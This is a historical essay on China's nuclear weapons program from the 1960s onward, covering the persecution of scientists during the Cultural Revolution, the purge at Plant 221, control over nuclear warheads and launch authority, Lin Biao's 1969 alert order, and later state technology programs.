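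But the article weakens its own case against Wang by reporting that 916 spent the three days after the takeover holding meetings about his crimes, under a slogan that called him the boss behind 915. The article dismisses this as theater. A simpler explanation is that Liu made the deal and Wang went along with it, perhaps because 916 looked likely to take the ministry anyway. Liu had carried the decision to both sides, and 916 speakers had only praise for him and threatened to demonstrate in the streets if anyone seized him. If so, both accounts are partly right, since the minister lost power that some of the ministry's leaders gave away.

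By May, 916's writers were also accusing Wang of secretly backing their enemies. Because each faction accused the minister of being the other's patron, he had little authority over either.

### Violence under military control

The next large clash came in April 1967, a month after the army took control of the ministry. It began over Liu Xuan, president of the ministry's First Academy, which developed rockets. 915's allies said he had spied for the Nationalists. 916 had denounced him for months, but by April it had decided he was guilty of mistakes rather than espionage, and its members shut him away from the crowds for a week.

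We have only 916's version of what followed. Its opponents surrounded the academy's headquarters for five days and nights, with more than 200 people by day and more than 1,000 in the evening. On 23 April they stormed the building, dragged people down the stairs by the hair and trampled them. 916 counted 230 of its members beaten, eleven of whom were hospitalized. It insists that nobody on its side hit back, but it also describes one member punching an attacker while another urged him not to hit too hard. The numbers may also be inflated, but a five-day siege would have been hard to invent.

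The fighting ended at half past twelve, after about three hours, when a military representative arrived and ordered the attackers out. So the army could stop a riot at the academy when it chose to. Military control had been in place for five weeks, but nobody had used it during the five days of siege. During the quarrel, 916 cited both the Sixteen Points and the army's Eight Articles to defend Liu Xuan, but nobody in the building could enforce them.

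Members of the 915 faction beat Yao Tongbin to death at his home on 8 June 1968, when the ministry had been under military control for almost fifteen months. Yao, who was 45, belonged to the rival 916 faction. He was a metallurgist who had earned a doctorate at Birmingham and worked at a foundry institute in Aachen before returning to China in 1957. He founded and directed the institute that developed materials for the missile program.

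The evidence points to members of 915 as Yao's killers. Yao was on the other side, and accounts that describe the killers as workers fit what we know of 915's membership. Accounts that blame "rebels" could mean either faction, because both claimed to be rebels. A court convicted two men in 1979 and sentenced them to 15 and 12 years in prison. It's much less clear whether 915's leaders ordered the attack. The two convictions suggest that a small group acted on a hatred that everyone in the ministry knew about.

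The officers in charge of the ministry were best placed to prevent the killing. They had soldiers, but after the orders of April 1967 they risked punishment for using them. An officer who guarded one engineer's door would also have seemed to take that engineer's side. Zhou had the authority to decide whom they should protect, but he ordered his list of protected specialists only after Yao was dead.

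### The founder of the satellite project

Zhao Jiuzhang was in a weaker position because he worked for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. Zhao, who had a doctorate from Berlin, wrote to Zhou in late 1964 urging him to start a satellite project. In 1966 he became head of the institute that designed the satellite.

Chinese biographies largely agree on what happened next. Activists at the Academy called him a "reactionary academic authority" and made him wear a placard with those words. They also held it against him that as a young man he had been a secretary to Dai Jitao, a senior Nationalist politician. In 1968 they sent him to do farm labor outside Beijing. He took an overdose of sleeping pills that October, at 61.

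The transfer of satellite work to the army took fourteen months, which Zhao spent in an institution that had turned against him. The move saved his project, but he did not return to it. Qian Xuesen, who led the new academy, had already chosen Sun Jiadong, a missile engineer in his thirties, to lead the satellite's design. Qian Ji, a space physicist who had organized much of the early work with Zhao, also lost his place and had no part in the launch.

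This may explain why nobody powerful fought harder for Zhao. Zhou and Nie Rongzhen could defend a scientist most easily by arguing that a weapon or a launch depended on him. Once younger men from the missile program could build a simpler satellite, that argument no longer worked for the older scientists. Zhao's reputation as the project's founder didn't help either, because activists treated a scientist's reputation as one of the charges against him.

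Three of the 23 scientists who later received the Two Bombs, One Satellite medal died in 1968. One of them, the aerodynamics expert Guo Yonghuai, was killed in a plane crash that December, so only the other two deaths count as failures of protection.

### The purge at Plant 221

Plant 221 looked like the safest place in the program, and Red Guards from a provincial university could hardly have entered it. In *The Agony of Jinyintan*, Yin (2021) draws on his time as a police official in Qinghai to describe the plant's defenses. Soldiers guarded every building, and anti-aircraft units covered the grassland outside. Employees in different units took separate routes to work and could not discuss their jobs with each other. Censors read their letters, and the plant had its own police bureau, whose existence was secret.

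These defenses protected against outsiders but not against the people who controlled the gates and the police, and they made a purge easier to carry out. Colleagues in other workshops could not know enough about an employee to vouch for him, and his family did not know where he worked. A leak or an accident also had to be somebody's fault in a place where even careless talk could lead to a labor camp.

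Officials had used the plant's security to excuse mass arrests once before. In 1958, when herders elsewhere in Qinghai were rebelling against the collectivization of their animals, the authorities in Haiyan County arrested 734 people around the site for allegedly conspiring. According to Yin, no rebellion took place in the county. Of those arrested, 631 owned guns because they belonged to wolf-hunting teams that the county itself had organized. Yin found that 17 people then died under interrogation, officials forced up to 9,000 herders off the land, and hundreds died on the journey (summarized in Buckley and Wu, 2018, *Where China Built Its Bomb, Dark Memories Haunt the Ruins*).

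In 1963, Yin joined an official inquiry into these events. His superiors asked for the facts without any opinion about right or wrong. The prevailing view was that the arrests had helped protect the bomb, and his colleagues made him delete a closing section that connected the arrests to the Great Leap Forward. The scientists who moved to the site knew little about any of this.

Political turmoil reached the plant after 1966. According to Buckley and Wu, people distrusted the base because the Soviets had helped build it, and rival factions fought there as they did in Beijing. The worst period began in late 1969. China had fought the Soviet Union on their border that March and feared a strike on its nuclear sites. Chinese accounts describe several incidents at the plant that year, including a fatal explosion, a burned power cable and missing secret papers. Investigators treated these incidents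 as the work of an organized spy ring.

#### The toll

The most widely circulated figures come from an article in the Chinese history magazine *Yanhuang Chunqiu*. It reports that by September 1971 more than 4,000 people had been persecuted, more than 310 had been permanently disabled, over 40 had killed themselves and five had been executed. Buckley and Wu give another set of figures from Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked in one of the plant's explosives workshops. By his count, officials detained and interrogated about 4,000 people, and about 50 were executed, were beaten to death or killed themselves.

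The two sets of figures agree well. Over 40 suicides and five executions make at least 46 deaths, so the rest of Wei's total of about 50 could be deaths from beatings. Wei saw one of these beatings, in which interrogators clubbed Qian Jin, one of the plant's leading scientists, who died a few days later.

Wei's agreement with the magazine is weaker evidence than it looks, because he may have taken his totals from the same records or veterans. He was in one workshop and could not have counted 4,000 interrogations himself. Roughly 4,000 victims and about 50 deaths still seem safe to accept, but the figure of 310 disabled is less certain because it has only one source. Up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived at the base at its peak. If the population was still near that level, interrogators questioned about one person in eight.

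#### Who ran it, and for whom

Formally, the bomb designers answered to the Second Ministry. From 1958, the ministry's Ninth Bureau was responsible for building the base, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). In February 1964 the bureau merged with the Beijing weapons institute to form the Ninth Academy. A purge should therefore have needed the consent of the academy's head and the minister above him, both of whom were under Zhou's commission.

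By 1969 this chain no longer worked, partly because of the effort to protect the program. Chinese histories usually say that the Ninth Academy passed from the ministry to the military's Defense Science and Technology Commission around 1968, as part of the army's takeover of defense research. The transfer shut out civilian activists, but it also let whoever controlled the armed forces send his own people to the base.

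Chinese accounts usually say that Zhao Qimin, a deputy commander of the navy, and Zhao Dengcheng of the air force ran the purge. The accounts describe both men as agents of Lin Biao, whose allies led those two services and handled the daily business of the Central Military Commission. The military's role seems well established, but Lin's personal role is less certain because these accounts appeared after his disgrace, when writers could safely blame him but not Mao.

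The timing supports a link to Lin's allies. The purge faded after Lin died in September 1971 and investigators began removing his associates, and nothing else at the plant had changed so suddenly. But the officers did not need a secret plan from Lin to justify the purge, because Mao had approved a national campaign in 1968 to "cleanse the class ranks" by finding hidden enemies in every workplace, and another in 1970 against counterrevolutionaries. The 1970 rules required provincial approval for death sentences, so if the officers followed them, people well outside the plant agreed to the five executions.

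Zhou was still premier and still headed the commission, but there is no good evidence about how much he knew or when. Rescue could depend on luck. Deng Jiaxian, a leading bomb designer, was facing interrogation in Qinghai in the summer of 1971 when Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist in the United States, visited China and asked to see his old friend. According to Deng's family, the government then had to bring Deng back to Beijing, but the others under interrogation had no such visitor.

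### What happened to the fifteen

The commission's founding members included the officials who could best have defended Plant 221, but most were no longer in a position to do so when the purge there began. The table shows their situation at the end of 1969, based on standard biographies, which have less detail on the industrial ministers than on the marshals and vice-premiers.

| Member | Outcome | Details |
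|---|---|---|
| Zhou Enlai | In office | Premier |
| Li Xiannian | In office | Attacked in 1967, but kept his Politburo seat |
| Nie Rongzhen | Sidelined | Sent out of Beijing in October 1969 |
| Li Fuchun | Sidelined | Lost his Politburo seat in April 1969 |
| Liu Jie | Purged | Lost control of the Second Ministry |
| Gao Yang | Purged | Lost the chemical ministry |
| Duan Junyi | Purged | Lost the First Ministry of Machine Building |
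| Luo Ruiqing | Imprisoned | Fell in December 1965; broke a leg in a suicide attempt |
| Bo Yibo | Imprisoned | Arrested in early 1967 as a "traitor" |
| Lu Dingyi | Imprisoned | Fell in May 1966 |
| Zhang Aiping | Imprisoned | Held for years |
| Wang Heshou | Imprisoned | Had left the metallurgy ministry before 1966 |
| He Long | Dead | Died in custody in June 1969, without proper medical care |
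| Zhao Erlu | Dead | Died in February 1967 while under attack |
| Sun Zhiyuan | Dead | Died of illness in October 1966 |

By this count three of the fifteen were dead, five were in prison, three had lost their posts without a long imprisonment that we can confirm, and two were sidelined. Only Zhou and Li Xiannian were still doing the kind of work the Party had chosen them for in 1962. Sun's death was probably natural, so it should not count as evidence of a purge. The line between "purged" and "imprisoned" is also uncertain for some ministers, because factions often locked officials up for months without formally arresting them.

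The Cultural Revolution ruined senior officials of every kind, not just those who worked on the bomb. Only 40 of the 87 surviving full members of the Central Committee attended its meeting in October 1968. Of the 13 commission members alive that month, four still took part in national politics. That is a slightly worse record than the Central Committee's, but with only 13 people the difference could easily be chance. A seat on the commission in charge of the country's most important weapons gave its holder no detectable protection.

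That mattered because the commission had worked through its members. Zhou had built it to get help from powerful people, which it did very well, but it had no way to protect members who lost their power. By 1968 officers were running many of the ministries, and the planners and industrial ministers he had relied on were in disgrace or under guard. The commission could still issue decisions because Zhou could still sign them, but he increasingly depended on the army to carry them out, and army officers relied on the Central Military Commission and Lin Biao for promotion.

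### Rivalry, suspicion, Lin and Mao

Factional rivalry best explains Yao's death. It also explains why the danger was so hard to remove, because the people who wanted to hurt him already had passes to the site. But it can't explain the later years at Plant 221, when outside officers were in charge and interrogated thousands of people.

Suspicion of foreign training appears in almost every case and clearly shaped the accusations. The CIA reported that Wang Ganchang, a senior physicist on the bomb, was accused of "relying too heavily on foreign textbooks and conventions". It listed him and Qian Sanqiang, who had trained in Paris, among the arrested nuclear scientists. Its information on Wang was shaky. It described him as a product of the University of California, where he had only made a research visit, long after his doctorate in Berlin. He was helping to run China's first underground nuclear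 test in September 1969, so any arrest must have been short.

Wang's return to work suggests that foreign study alone doesn't explain who was persecuted. Of the 23 medal winners, 19 had studied at a foreign university, 18 of them in Western countries. If a Western degree had been enough to ruin a scientist, the program would have lost nearly all its leaders. Most of them kept working, and Qian Xuesen, who had spent twenty years in the United States, gained responsibilities. Few of the 4,000 victims at Plant 221 could have studied abroad, since most of the people there were workers, technicians and young graduates of Chinese universities. A foreign degree could be used against a scientist, but whether it was depended on his local enemies and on who was willing to protect him.

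Lin Biao's network could explain the military cases. He and Luo Ruiqing had become enemies by 1965, he distrusted He Long as a rival marshal, and his allies supplied the officers at Plant 221. The network does little to explain the persecution of Zhao Jiuzhang, because civilians at the Academy tormented him. Bo Yibo and Lu Dingyi fell in a purge of the Party leadership that Mao wanted for his own reasons, and Lin's power also came from Mao.

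Mao does not seem to have wanted any of these scientists dead, and no order from him against them is known. He wanted the bombs, and he approved most of the protections that Zhou and Nie proposed. But he also wanted people to attack authority in their own workplaces, and he let them disable the courts, prosecutors and Party committees that might have held them back. Most weapons programs have local quarrels and spy scares, but in this one they led to deaths because the officials who would normally have intervened had lost their posts or were afraid of losing them.

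Even a direct promise from Mao did not protect He Long. According to He Long's biographers, Mao told him in September 1966 not to worry, because Mao would protect him. But Lin kept accusing him. In January 1967 Zhou took He Long and his wife into his own home, and a little over a week later he moved them to a house in the hills west of Beijing for safety. Lin's subordinates gradually took control of that house, and He Long died in their custody two years later.

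## Who controlled the finished weapons

By the late 1960s, Lin Biao's allies were running the daily business of the Central Military Commission, which commanded China's new nuclear missile force. China got its first usable nuclear weapons when its senior commanders distrusted one another and several were in prison.

Using a nuclear weapon requires the authority to order its use, custody of the warhead and the physical ability to launch it. That ability depends on a working missile or aircraft, a trained crew and any codes the weapon needs.

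Other countries have often given the authority to order a launch and the technical ability to carry it out to different people. Until the early 1990s, the commander of an American missile submarine had the technical ability to launch without outside input, although only the president had the authority to order it (*Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, a collection of case studies, Sokolski and Tertrais 2013). In France, Charles de Gaulle had the authority but at first relied on his commanders to recognize his voice.

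Running the program did not confer any of these powers. Zhou's commission was outside the military chain of command, and the designers at Plant 221 had no missiles. However, one development body, the Defense Science and Technology Commission, kept custody of finished warheads because China's leaders gave it the separate job of storing them.

### The pledge of October 1964

China announced its first rule on nuclear use on the day of its first test. Zhou's drafters had prepared the government statement, and Mao and other leaders had approved it. In it, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, presented the bomb as a defense against American threats, and called for a world summit to ban and destroy all such weapons. According to *Making China's nuclear war plan* (Lewis and Xue, 2012), China has not substantially changed this declared policy since.

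The pledge set a condition for using the bomb but didn't specify who would judge whether it had been met. After an attack, someone would have had to decide which country was responsible and whether to strike back. The leaders who approved the pledge could also have withdrawn it, since it was a policy statement, not a law.

China gave up little by promising not to use nuclear weapons first. In October 1964 it had a nuclear device on a tower but no way to deliver one to an enemy. Even later, Lewis and Xue argue, its arsenal was so small and vulnerable that striking first would have been close to suicide. But the pledge did make it easier to store warheads away from missiles as a precaution. A country that plans to fire only after an attack can do this, though an enemy might then destroy the store first.

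No published rule from Mao's lifetime specifies who could order a launch. Mao chaired both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so officers would almost certainly have accepted an order from him, and Zhou and Lin were very unlikely to openly claim the right to fire without him. Both judgments are inferences from Mao's position. Lewis and Xue write that leaders from Mao to Nie Rongzhen limited the force to the minimum needed for retaliation and gave almost no other details. China had no explicit nuclear strategy until the late 1980s.

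The detailed procedures that writers often describe belong to later decades. Lewis and Xue reconstruct them from Chinese sources published between 1994 and 2004. In their account, the Politburo Standing Committee decides on a nuclear response and transfers authority to the Central Military Commission. The General Staff passes orders to the missile force, which has four levels of readiness. Crews first receive a preparatory order and may launch only after a formal one. They then follow numbered cards that list the targets, the missiles to use and the firing sequence. The missile force had nothing so elaborate in 1966, and political chaos slowed its work on operational plans over the next ten years.

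### Separate hands for missiles and warheads

The Party formally established the Second Artillery on 1 July 1966, under the Central Military Commission. Chinese accounts credit Zhou with the name, which made the missile force sound like ordinary artillery. The new force was responsible for missiles, but another organization kept the warheads.

That organization was 22 Base, a military unit near Plant 221 in Qinghai. Mark Stokes, a specialist on the Chinese military, gives the fullest account of it in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais's collection. In 1958 Mao had the staff of an infantry school in Henan look for places to test and store missiles and warheads. The school's commandant, Major General Jia Qianrui, led the search for a storage site, and soldiers reportedly finished the first tunnel there in 1964. One of the base's regiments guarded Plant 221, and another unit stored the warheads.

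The base came under the Defense Science and Technology Commission by 1965 and stayed there until 1979, when the Central Military Commission transferred it to the Second Artillery. So for the rest of Mao's life, the Second Artillery had no peacetime control over the warheads for its missiles, and the air force had none over the bombs it would have dropped.

Stokes had limited evidence, including newspaper reports and a petition from retired soldiers of the base. A 1971 American intelligence estimate, which he cites, partly confirms his account. Its analysts placed a central store in a ridge about 12 nautical miles from the weapons plant, but they couldn't tell whether the warheads would stay there until a crisis or the launch bases kept some of their own.

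| Power | Mao's last decade | Known only for later decades |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to order use | Almost certainly Mao, but no published procedure | Standing Committee decides; Central Military Commission gives the order |
| Custody of warheads | 22 Base, under the Defense Science and Technology Commission | 22 Base, under the Second Artillery from 1979, with a few warheads at each missile base |
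| Ability to launch | Second Artillery and air force, once they received warheads | Second Artillery, with formal alert levels and launch cards |

This arrangement would have made it hard for a rebellious missile commander to start a nuclear war, because he would have needed a different organization to supply the warhead. It offered less protection against a bad order from the top. Both organizations answered to the Central Military Commission, so an official who could give orders in its name could try to bring the warheads and missiles together. The risk grew in 1969, when Nie, a marshal outside Lin's circle who had been in charge of the warheads, lost his post at the Defense Science and Technology Commission.

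In early 1967, violence came close to the storage site. Red Guards had taken over the provincial newspaper in Xining, the capital of Qinghai, and on 23 February the deputy commander of the provincial military district, Zhao Yongfu, sent troops to retake the building. According to Stokes, the troops killed 169 civilians and injured 178. On 5 March, at Nie's urging, Zhou authorized martial law in the province and sent the army to take control of Plant 221. Jia, the general who had chosen the storage site, headed the five-man committee in charge, which gave him power over the factory too.

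Jia's appointment probably made the warheads safer from crowds. But officers in Qinghai soon had reason to doubt that Beijing would support them if they used force. According to the usual Chinese accounts, Beijing condemned the shooting in Xining within weeks and imprisoned Zhao.

By 1969 Jia was preparing to move the main store to Taibai County, in the mountains of Shaanxi. Stokes offers three possible reasons: the 1958 survey had already listed Taibai as a reserve site, Qinghai had proved unstable, and Taibai was farther from the Soviet border. He also argues that the Cultural Revolution led China to prefer tight central storage. It may well have strengthened that preference, but it can't have created it, because the survey and the first tunnel both came earlier.

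### The missile over Chinese territory

On 27 October 1966 a Dongfeng-2 missile carried a 12-kiloton warhead from Gansu province over populated areas to a target in Xinjiang, where it exploded as planned. Nie later wrote that the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate" if the warhead had gone off early or missed its target area.

Some writers have treated this flight as a loss of control. Stokes writes that the new Second Artillery carried it out under the influence of radicals who wanted to speed up the nuclear program, and that some saw it as unauthorized. In November 2014, a journalist who had written a respected book on American nuclear weapons claimed that Red Guards had launched the missile, perhaps without permission.

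Gregory Kulacki, a China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, rejected both versions. In *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (2015), he pointed out that Stokes's chapter cites only one source for the claim, a 1985 article taken from Nie's memoirs. In that article, Nie describes a careful process that led Mao and Zhou to authorize the test.

Chinese histories describe the same process in more detail. In early 1966 the institutes involved reported to the Central Military Commission on whether the test was feasible. On 11 March Zhou chaired a meeting in the Great Hall of the People at which officials decided to go ahead. He told them that if the worst happened, it would be a crime against the Chinese people. According to a 2011 history by Tao Chun and Chen Huaiguo, which Kulacki cites, nobody clapped at the end and people left quietly.

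The leaders accepted the danger because they thought China needed a weapon it could deliver. Its aircraft were so old that American or Soviet fighters could easily have shot them down. Unlike the United States, China also had no practical way to hold the test over an ocean. Tao and Chen write that US defense secretary Robert McNamara had predicted that China would need five years to produce a nuclear-armed missile.

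Kulacki admits one weakness in his case. The Chinese archives are closed, even to trusted researchers in China's own weapons laboratories, and official historians would have had good reason to hide an unauthorized nuclear launch. But the timing supports him, because the schedule that Zhou passed on after the first atomic test, before the Red Guards or the Second Artillery existed, already set 1966 as the date for a nuclear-armed missile. The Second Artillery's role in the launch is also doubtful. By Stokes's own account, the missile base in Gansu belonged to the Defense Science and Technology Commission, and Chinese histories usually credit a seven-man crew from that base with the launch.

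Mao and Zhou therefore almost certainly authorized the flight. Red Guards were a threat to it in a different way, because they were seizing trains all over China. According to Kulacki, leaders at the Qinghai plant telephoned Zhou and begged him to keep Red Guards off the train that would carry the warheads to the test. A crowd that seized the train would have had custody of a nuclear weapon without the authority to use it or the ability to launch it, and perhaps without knowing it was on board.

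### Reported threats to the test site

The evidence for the threats to Lop Nur, the test site in Xinjiang, is much weaker. Stokes reports that in February 1967 Wang Enmao, who commanded the Xinjiang Military Region, threatened to take the site by force if Mao didn't restrain the Red Guards. He also reports that the month before, radicals from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, tried to occupy nuclear facilities, but Nie had them intercepted.

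Stokes gives no source of his own for either story. The only note in the paragraph follows his account of the shooting in Xining and cites a general history of the Cultural Revolution. In the introduction to the same book, Bruno Tertrais dates Wang's threat to around December 1966 and calls it indirect. Which account is right matters because setting Mao a condition would have been close to mutiny, while warning Beijing that disorder might force Wang to occupy the site could have been a request for help.

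Wang had a motive, because Red Guards were attacking his administration, and the means, because he had troops in the region. The story may have grown from a real warning, but without the text of a message or a witness to it, we can't treat it as an established case of nuclear blackmail.

Even if Wang did make the threat, taking Lop Nur would not have given him a nuclear force. The warheads were in Qinghai, and a device would normally have been at Lop Nur only around the time of a test. Wang could have delayed the hydrogen bomb, which mattered greatly to Mao, but he could not have fired a missile. France faced a more dangerous situation in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled against de Gaulle while a nuclear device was at the French test site there. The officers in charge of the device had to consider whose orders to obey, and it exploded in a test during the revolt.

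If Wang hoped to protect his position by threatening the site, he failed, because by 1969 Long Shujin had replaced him as commander in Xinjiang. Mao could tolerate a regional commander for a while and remove him once the province was calmer, but this approach works only if the commander doesn't use what he controls in the meantime.

### Lin Biao's order of October 1969

Lin's alert order is the hardest case because it came from inside the chain of command. China and the Soviet Union had been fighting on their border since 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on Zhenbao Island. A study by CNA, an American defense research organization, describes a clear chain of command for that attack. Mao approved the plan and authorized Zhou to oversee it, and the Central Military Commission took direct control of the operation.

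Soviet pressure then grew. After a second battle on 15 March, Moscow broadcast warnings in Mandarin about the power of its nuclear rockets. Mao told a meeting that day that China's nuclear bases should prepare for enemy bombing, an instruction to protect the bases rather than to ready missiles for launch. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official "point blank" how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear installations.

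By October the two governments had agreed to talks in Beijing, but Chinese leaders feared that Moscow would use them as cover for a surprise attack, though CNA notes that they had little reliable evidence for this. Mao went to Wuhan and Lin to Suzhou, and the general staff moved into a bunker outside Beijing. Nie's departure for Handan that month was part of the same evacuation. Lin then ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 planes and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases, according to O'Neill in *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*.

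The order came from Lin, but other men shaped the version that reached the troops. According to the usual Chinese accounts, he dictated several points to a secretary in Suzhou, who passed them to the chief of staff, Huang Yongsheng. A deputy chief of staff, Yan Zhongchuan, sent them out on the evening of 18 October under the heading "Vice-Chairman Lin's Number One Order." That title seems to have come from how Yan numbered messages, but it later helped make a list of precautions look like a claim to supreme command.

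Mao probably did not approve the order beforehand. Stokes writes that Lin apparently acted without Mao's clearance, that people viewed the order as close to a coup, and that it infuriated Mao. The head of Mao's guards, Wang Dongxing, recalled that Mao saw the text only after it had gone out, and that he burned the paper. Lin's secretary, Zhang Yunsheng, recalled that Lin's wife arranged to send the text to Mao as well. Neither man described Mao consenting beforehand. Both published their accounts after Lin's disgrace, when the Party was treating the order as a rehearsal for seizing power.

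Lin probably made an urgent military decision that he thought fell within his job, and it alarmed Mao by showing him how much of the army could move on someone else's orders. Mao had left Beijing because of the same fear that led Lin to disperse the army, so Lin could reasonably have thought he was carrying out Mao's wishes. The evidence doesn't establish that Lin was preparing a coup, and scattering tanks and aircraft would have been an odd way to prepare one.

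The alert almost certainly covered the missile units. CNA writes that on 18 October China put its "rudimentary nuclear forces on full alert," for the first and only time. The text that Lin's secretary later published mentions tanks, aircraft and artillery but not missiles. Some Chinese accounts explain the omission by saying that the General Staff sent the Second Artillery a separate order the same evening. If they are right, staff officers may have decided what Lin's general instructions meant for the country's nuclear missiles while Mao and Lin were in different cities.

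We don't know what "full alert" meant. Crews might have moved missiles to their launch sites, or they might only have canceled leave and posted more guards. Above all, no available account shows whether 22 Base received an order to hand over warheads. Without warheads, the Second Artillery could have prepared its missiles but not launched a nuclear attack, and Lin's order would have been much less dangerous than it sounded.

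The feared attack never came, and the talks opened in Beijing on 20 October. Lewis and Xue argue that China's small arsenal deterred Moscow that year and that Mao knew it. CNA puts more weight on Moscow's success in using nuclear threats to make China negotiate. Both may be right, since Moscow could have wanted talks and also feared retaliation from a few surviving Chinese missiles.

### If Mao and Lin had given different orders

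The alert of October 1969 shows that Lin could change the readiness of the armed forces before Mao had a chance to object. Mao had the final say, but in a nuclear crisis a leader can use that authority only if he hears of an order in time to stop it. We can't tell from this case whom the missile crews would have obeyed, because Mao had not forbidden the alert before it went out and so no officer had to choose between him and Lin.

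Keeping warheads away from missiles gave Mao some of that time. An unauthorized launch would have needed the custodians, the transport troops and the missile crew to cooperate, and any of them could have stopped to ask Beijing for confirmation. In the late 1960s, though, a question to the Central Military Commission might have reached one of Lin's allies. Stokes concludes that "no amount of physical security can shelter a nuclear arsenal" from chaos at the top of a government. The Chinese arrangements support his conclusion, because they separated the people who handled the weapons but not those who could give them orders.

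Two years later, Mao faced a dispute over command, though it concerned an aircraft rather than a warhead. On the night of 12 September 1971, Zhou learned that an air force plane was waiting for Lin at an airfield near the coast. According to the Party's later account, Zhou ruled that it could take off only on the joint order of four named officials, including himself. The navy's political commissar, Li Zuopeng, an ally of Lin's, allegedly relayed this as requiring an order from only one of the four. Li denied changing the instruction. The plane took off with Lin on board and without permission from any of the four, because its pilot was willing to fly and nobody at the airfield stopped him.

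## What became of the model, from 1976 to Xi Jinping's AI policy

Zhou Enlai died in January 1976 and Mao in September, but the Central Special Commission remained in place. Its members included Deng Xiaoping, who returned to power in 1977 as a vice-chairman of the Party and of the Central Military Commission, and Zhang Aiping, who had been imprisoned before becoming head of the Defense Science and Technology Commission. In 1978 and 1979 they and other members met Zhu Guangya, a physicist who carried proposals between the weapons designers and the leadership, to discuss which weapons should come first.

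Party leaders had already settled the main list of goals. Chinese accounts usually date it to September 1977 and give it three items: fire an intercontinental missile over its full range into the Pacific (achieved in 1980), launch a missile from a submarine (1982), and put a communications satellite into orbit (1984). The 1982 launch was from a conventional submarine, while the success that Erickson dates to 1988 was from a nuclear-powered one.

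Deng and Zhang could probably have made the same choices through their military posts, so their meetings with Zhu are better evidence that the commission still existed than that it still had much power.

Its work was also shrinking. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung 2025) describes how Deng put economic growth first and sharply cut funding for strategic technology. In 1982 the government merged the Defense Science and Technology Commission with the Defense Industry Office, which had housed Zhou's staff. The merger left fewer rival organizations for a committee of their chiefs to coordinate.

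### Li Peng's space group

In 1989 the government created a leading group for space, a small committee of senior officials from several agencies, under Premier Li Peng. The group later revived the name Central Special Commission.

Its best-known decision was to back crewed spaceflight. In the usual Chinese chronology, the commission asked for a feasibility study in January 1992 and endorsed the plan that August. The Politburo Standing Committee, under Jiang Zemin, gave final approval on 21 September, and the first Chinese astronaut flew in 2003. As with the 1964 bomb test, the Party's top leaders made the final decision after the commission had prepared it. But Li's commission began as a space committee, and it has few clear links to the body Zhou ran apart from its name and having the premier as chairman.

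Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know whether the commission still exists. Kristin Burke, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, tried to find out in 2022 and could not. Cheung's later survey is weak evidence that it no longer matters. He names three bodies in charge of strategic technology today and mentions the commission only as a Cold War forerunner. But China publishes very little about military research, so he could easily have missed a fourth.

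### The weapons scientists' letter

The plan for crewed spaceflight came out of the 863 program, a civilian and military research effort that veterans of Two Bombs, One Satellite had proposed. In March 1986 four scientists wrote to Deng: Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist; Wang Daheng, an optics specialist; Yang Jiachi, who worked on satellite control; and Chen Fangyun, a radio engineer. They worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield, and about similar programs in Europe and Japan. They argued that China could not afford to match these programs but had to follow the main fields closely or fall too far behind to catch up.

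According to the usual Chinese accounts, the letter reached Deng through his son-in-law, who worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Within two days, Deng wrote on it that officials should decide quickly. The program was named after the year and month of the letter. Scientists who had made their names under Mao could still bypass the ministries through personal access to a leader, whose note could still start a national program.

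The 863 program worked quite differently from the bomb project. It covered seven fields: biotechnology, space, information technology, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Panels of experts chose many of the projects. The military's science body managed space and lasers, and a civilian commission managed the other five fields. One of the program's themes was intelligent computers, so it was also an early source of state money for AI research in China.

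The 863 program's budget is usually given as 10 billion yuan over fifteen years. Cheung calls the funding "shoestring", which seems fair for seven fields over that period. Zhou's commission had to build bombs, missiles and a satellite, and it could take factories and people from other work to do so. The managers of 863 were keeping up with research in many fields and had no comparable power. The program ran until 2016, when the government folded it into a new research scheme.

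Weapons became a higher priority again after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Chinese leaders responded with the 995 program, which Cheung says the top leadership oversaw directly. It funded projects including anti-ship ballistic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. A "995" leading group under the Central Military Commission still handles defense technology. The closest successor to Zhou's commission, at least for weapons, may therefore belong to the military.

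### The new whole-nation system

Xi again held up the bomb program as an example for civilian technology. He made his 2018 remark about tightened belts on a trip to Wuhan that included a chip factory, less than two weeks after the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American parts. The Party adopted the "new whole-nation system" as policy at a Central Committee meeting in October 2019.

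Xi chaired the meeting that approved a fuller definition of the system in September 2022. In Cheung's translation, the system is a way of organizing work on core technologies and "bottleneck" areas, where foreign suppliers could cut China off. The market is supposed to play the decisive role in allocating resources, while the government assigns responsibilities and combines state laboratories with resources from the rest of society. The new element, according to the resolution, is "better integration between a proactive government and an efficient market."

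| | Bomb program | New whole-nation system |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Ministries, state institutes, universities and the army | State-owned companies, universities, institutes and private firms |
| How they join | By order of the Party or the commission | By state appointment, competitive bid or agreement between firms |
| Who pays | The state | The state, companies and investors |
| Who uses the result | Mainly the armed forces | Companies and consumers as well as the state |

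The bomb took dozens of institutes and several ministries, so Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites are wrong about it when they argue that older technologies such as nuclear weapons belonged to a single industry and that the state could therefore give each project to one research organization. They contrast these technologies with AI and quantum technology, which they say need large teams from many fields. Unlike then, a company can now compete for part of the work, sell the product and keep a profit. In the Chang'e 4 moon mission, for example, officials accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry.

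China still tries out these methods in its space program. Burke's *Space Sector is Test Bed for New Whole-of-Nation System* describes officials further merging the crewed and robotic lunar programs and creating separate offices for commercial space and deep-space exploration.

The state still dominates the most important projects. Cheung counts about two dozen central "innovation consortia", which are groups of companies, universities and institutes. State agencies set up most of them and put a state-owned company in charge. Local organizations form the thousands of looser consortia in the provinces mainly for commercial reasons, so these come closer to the market half of the definition.

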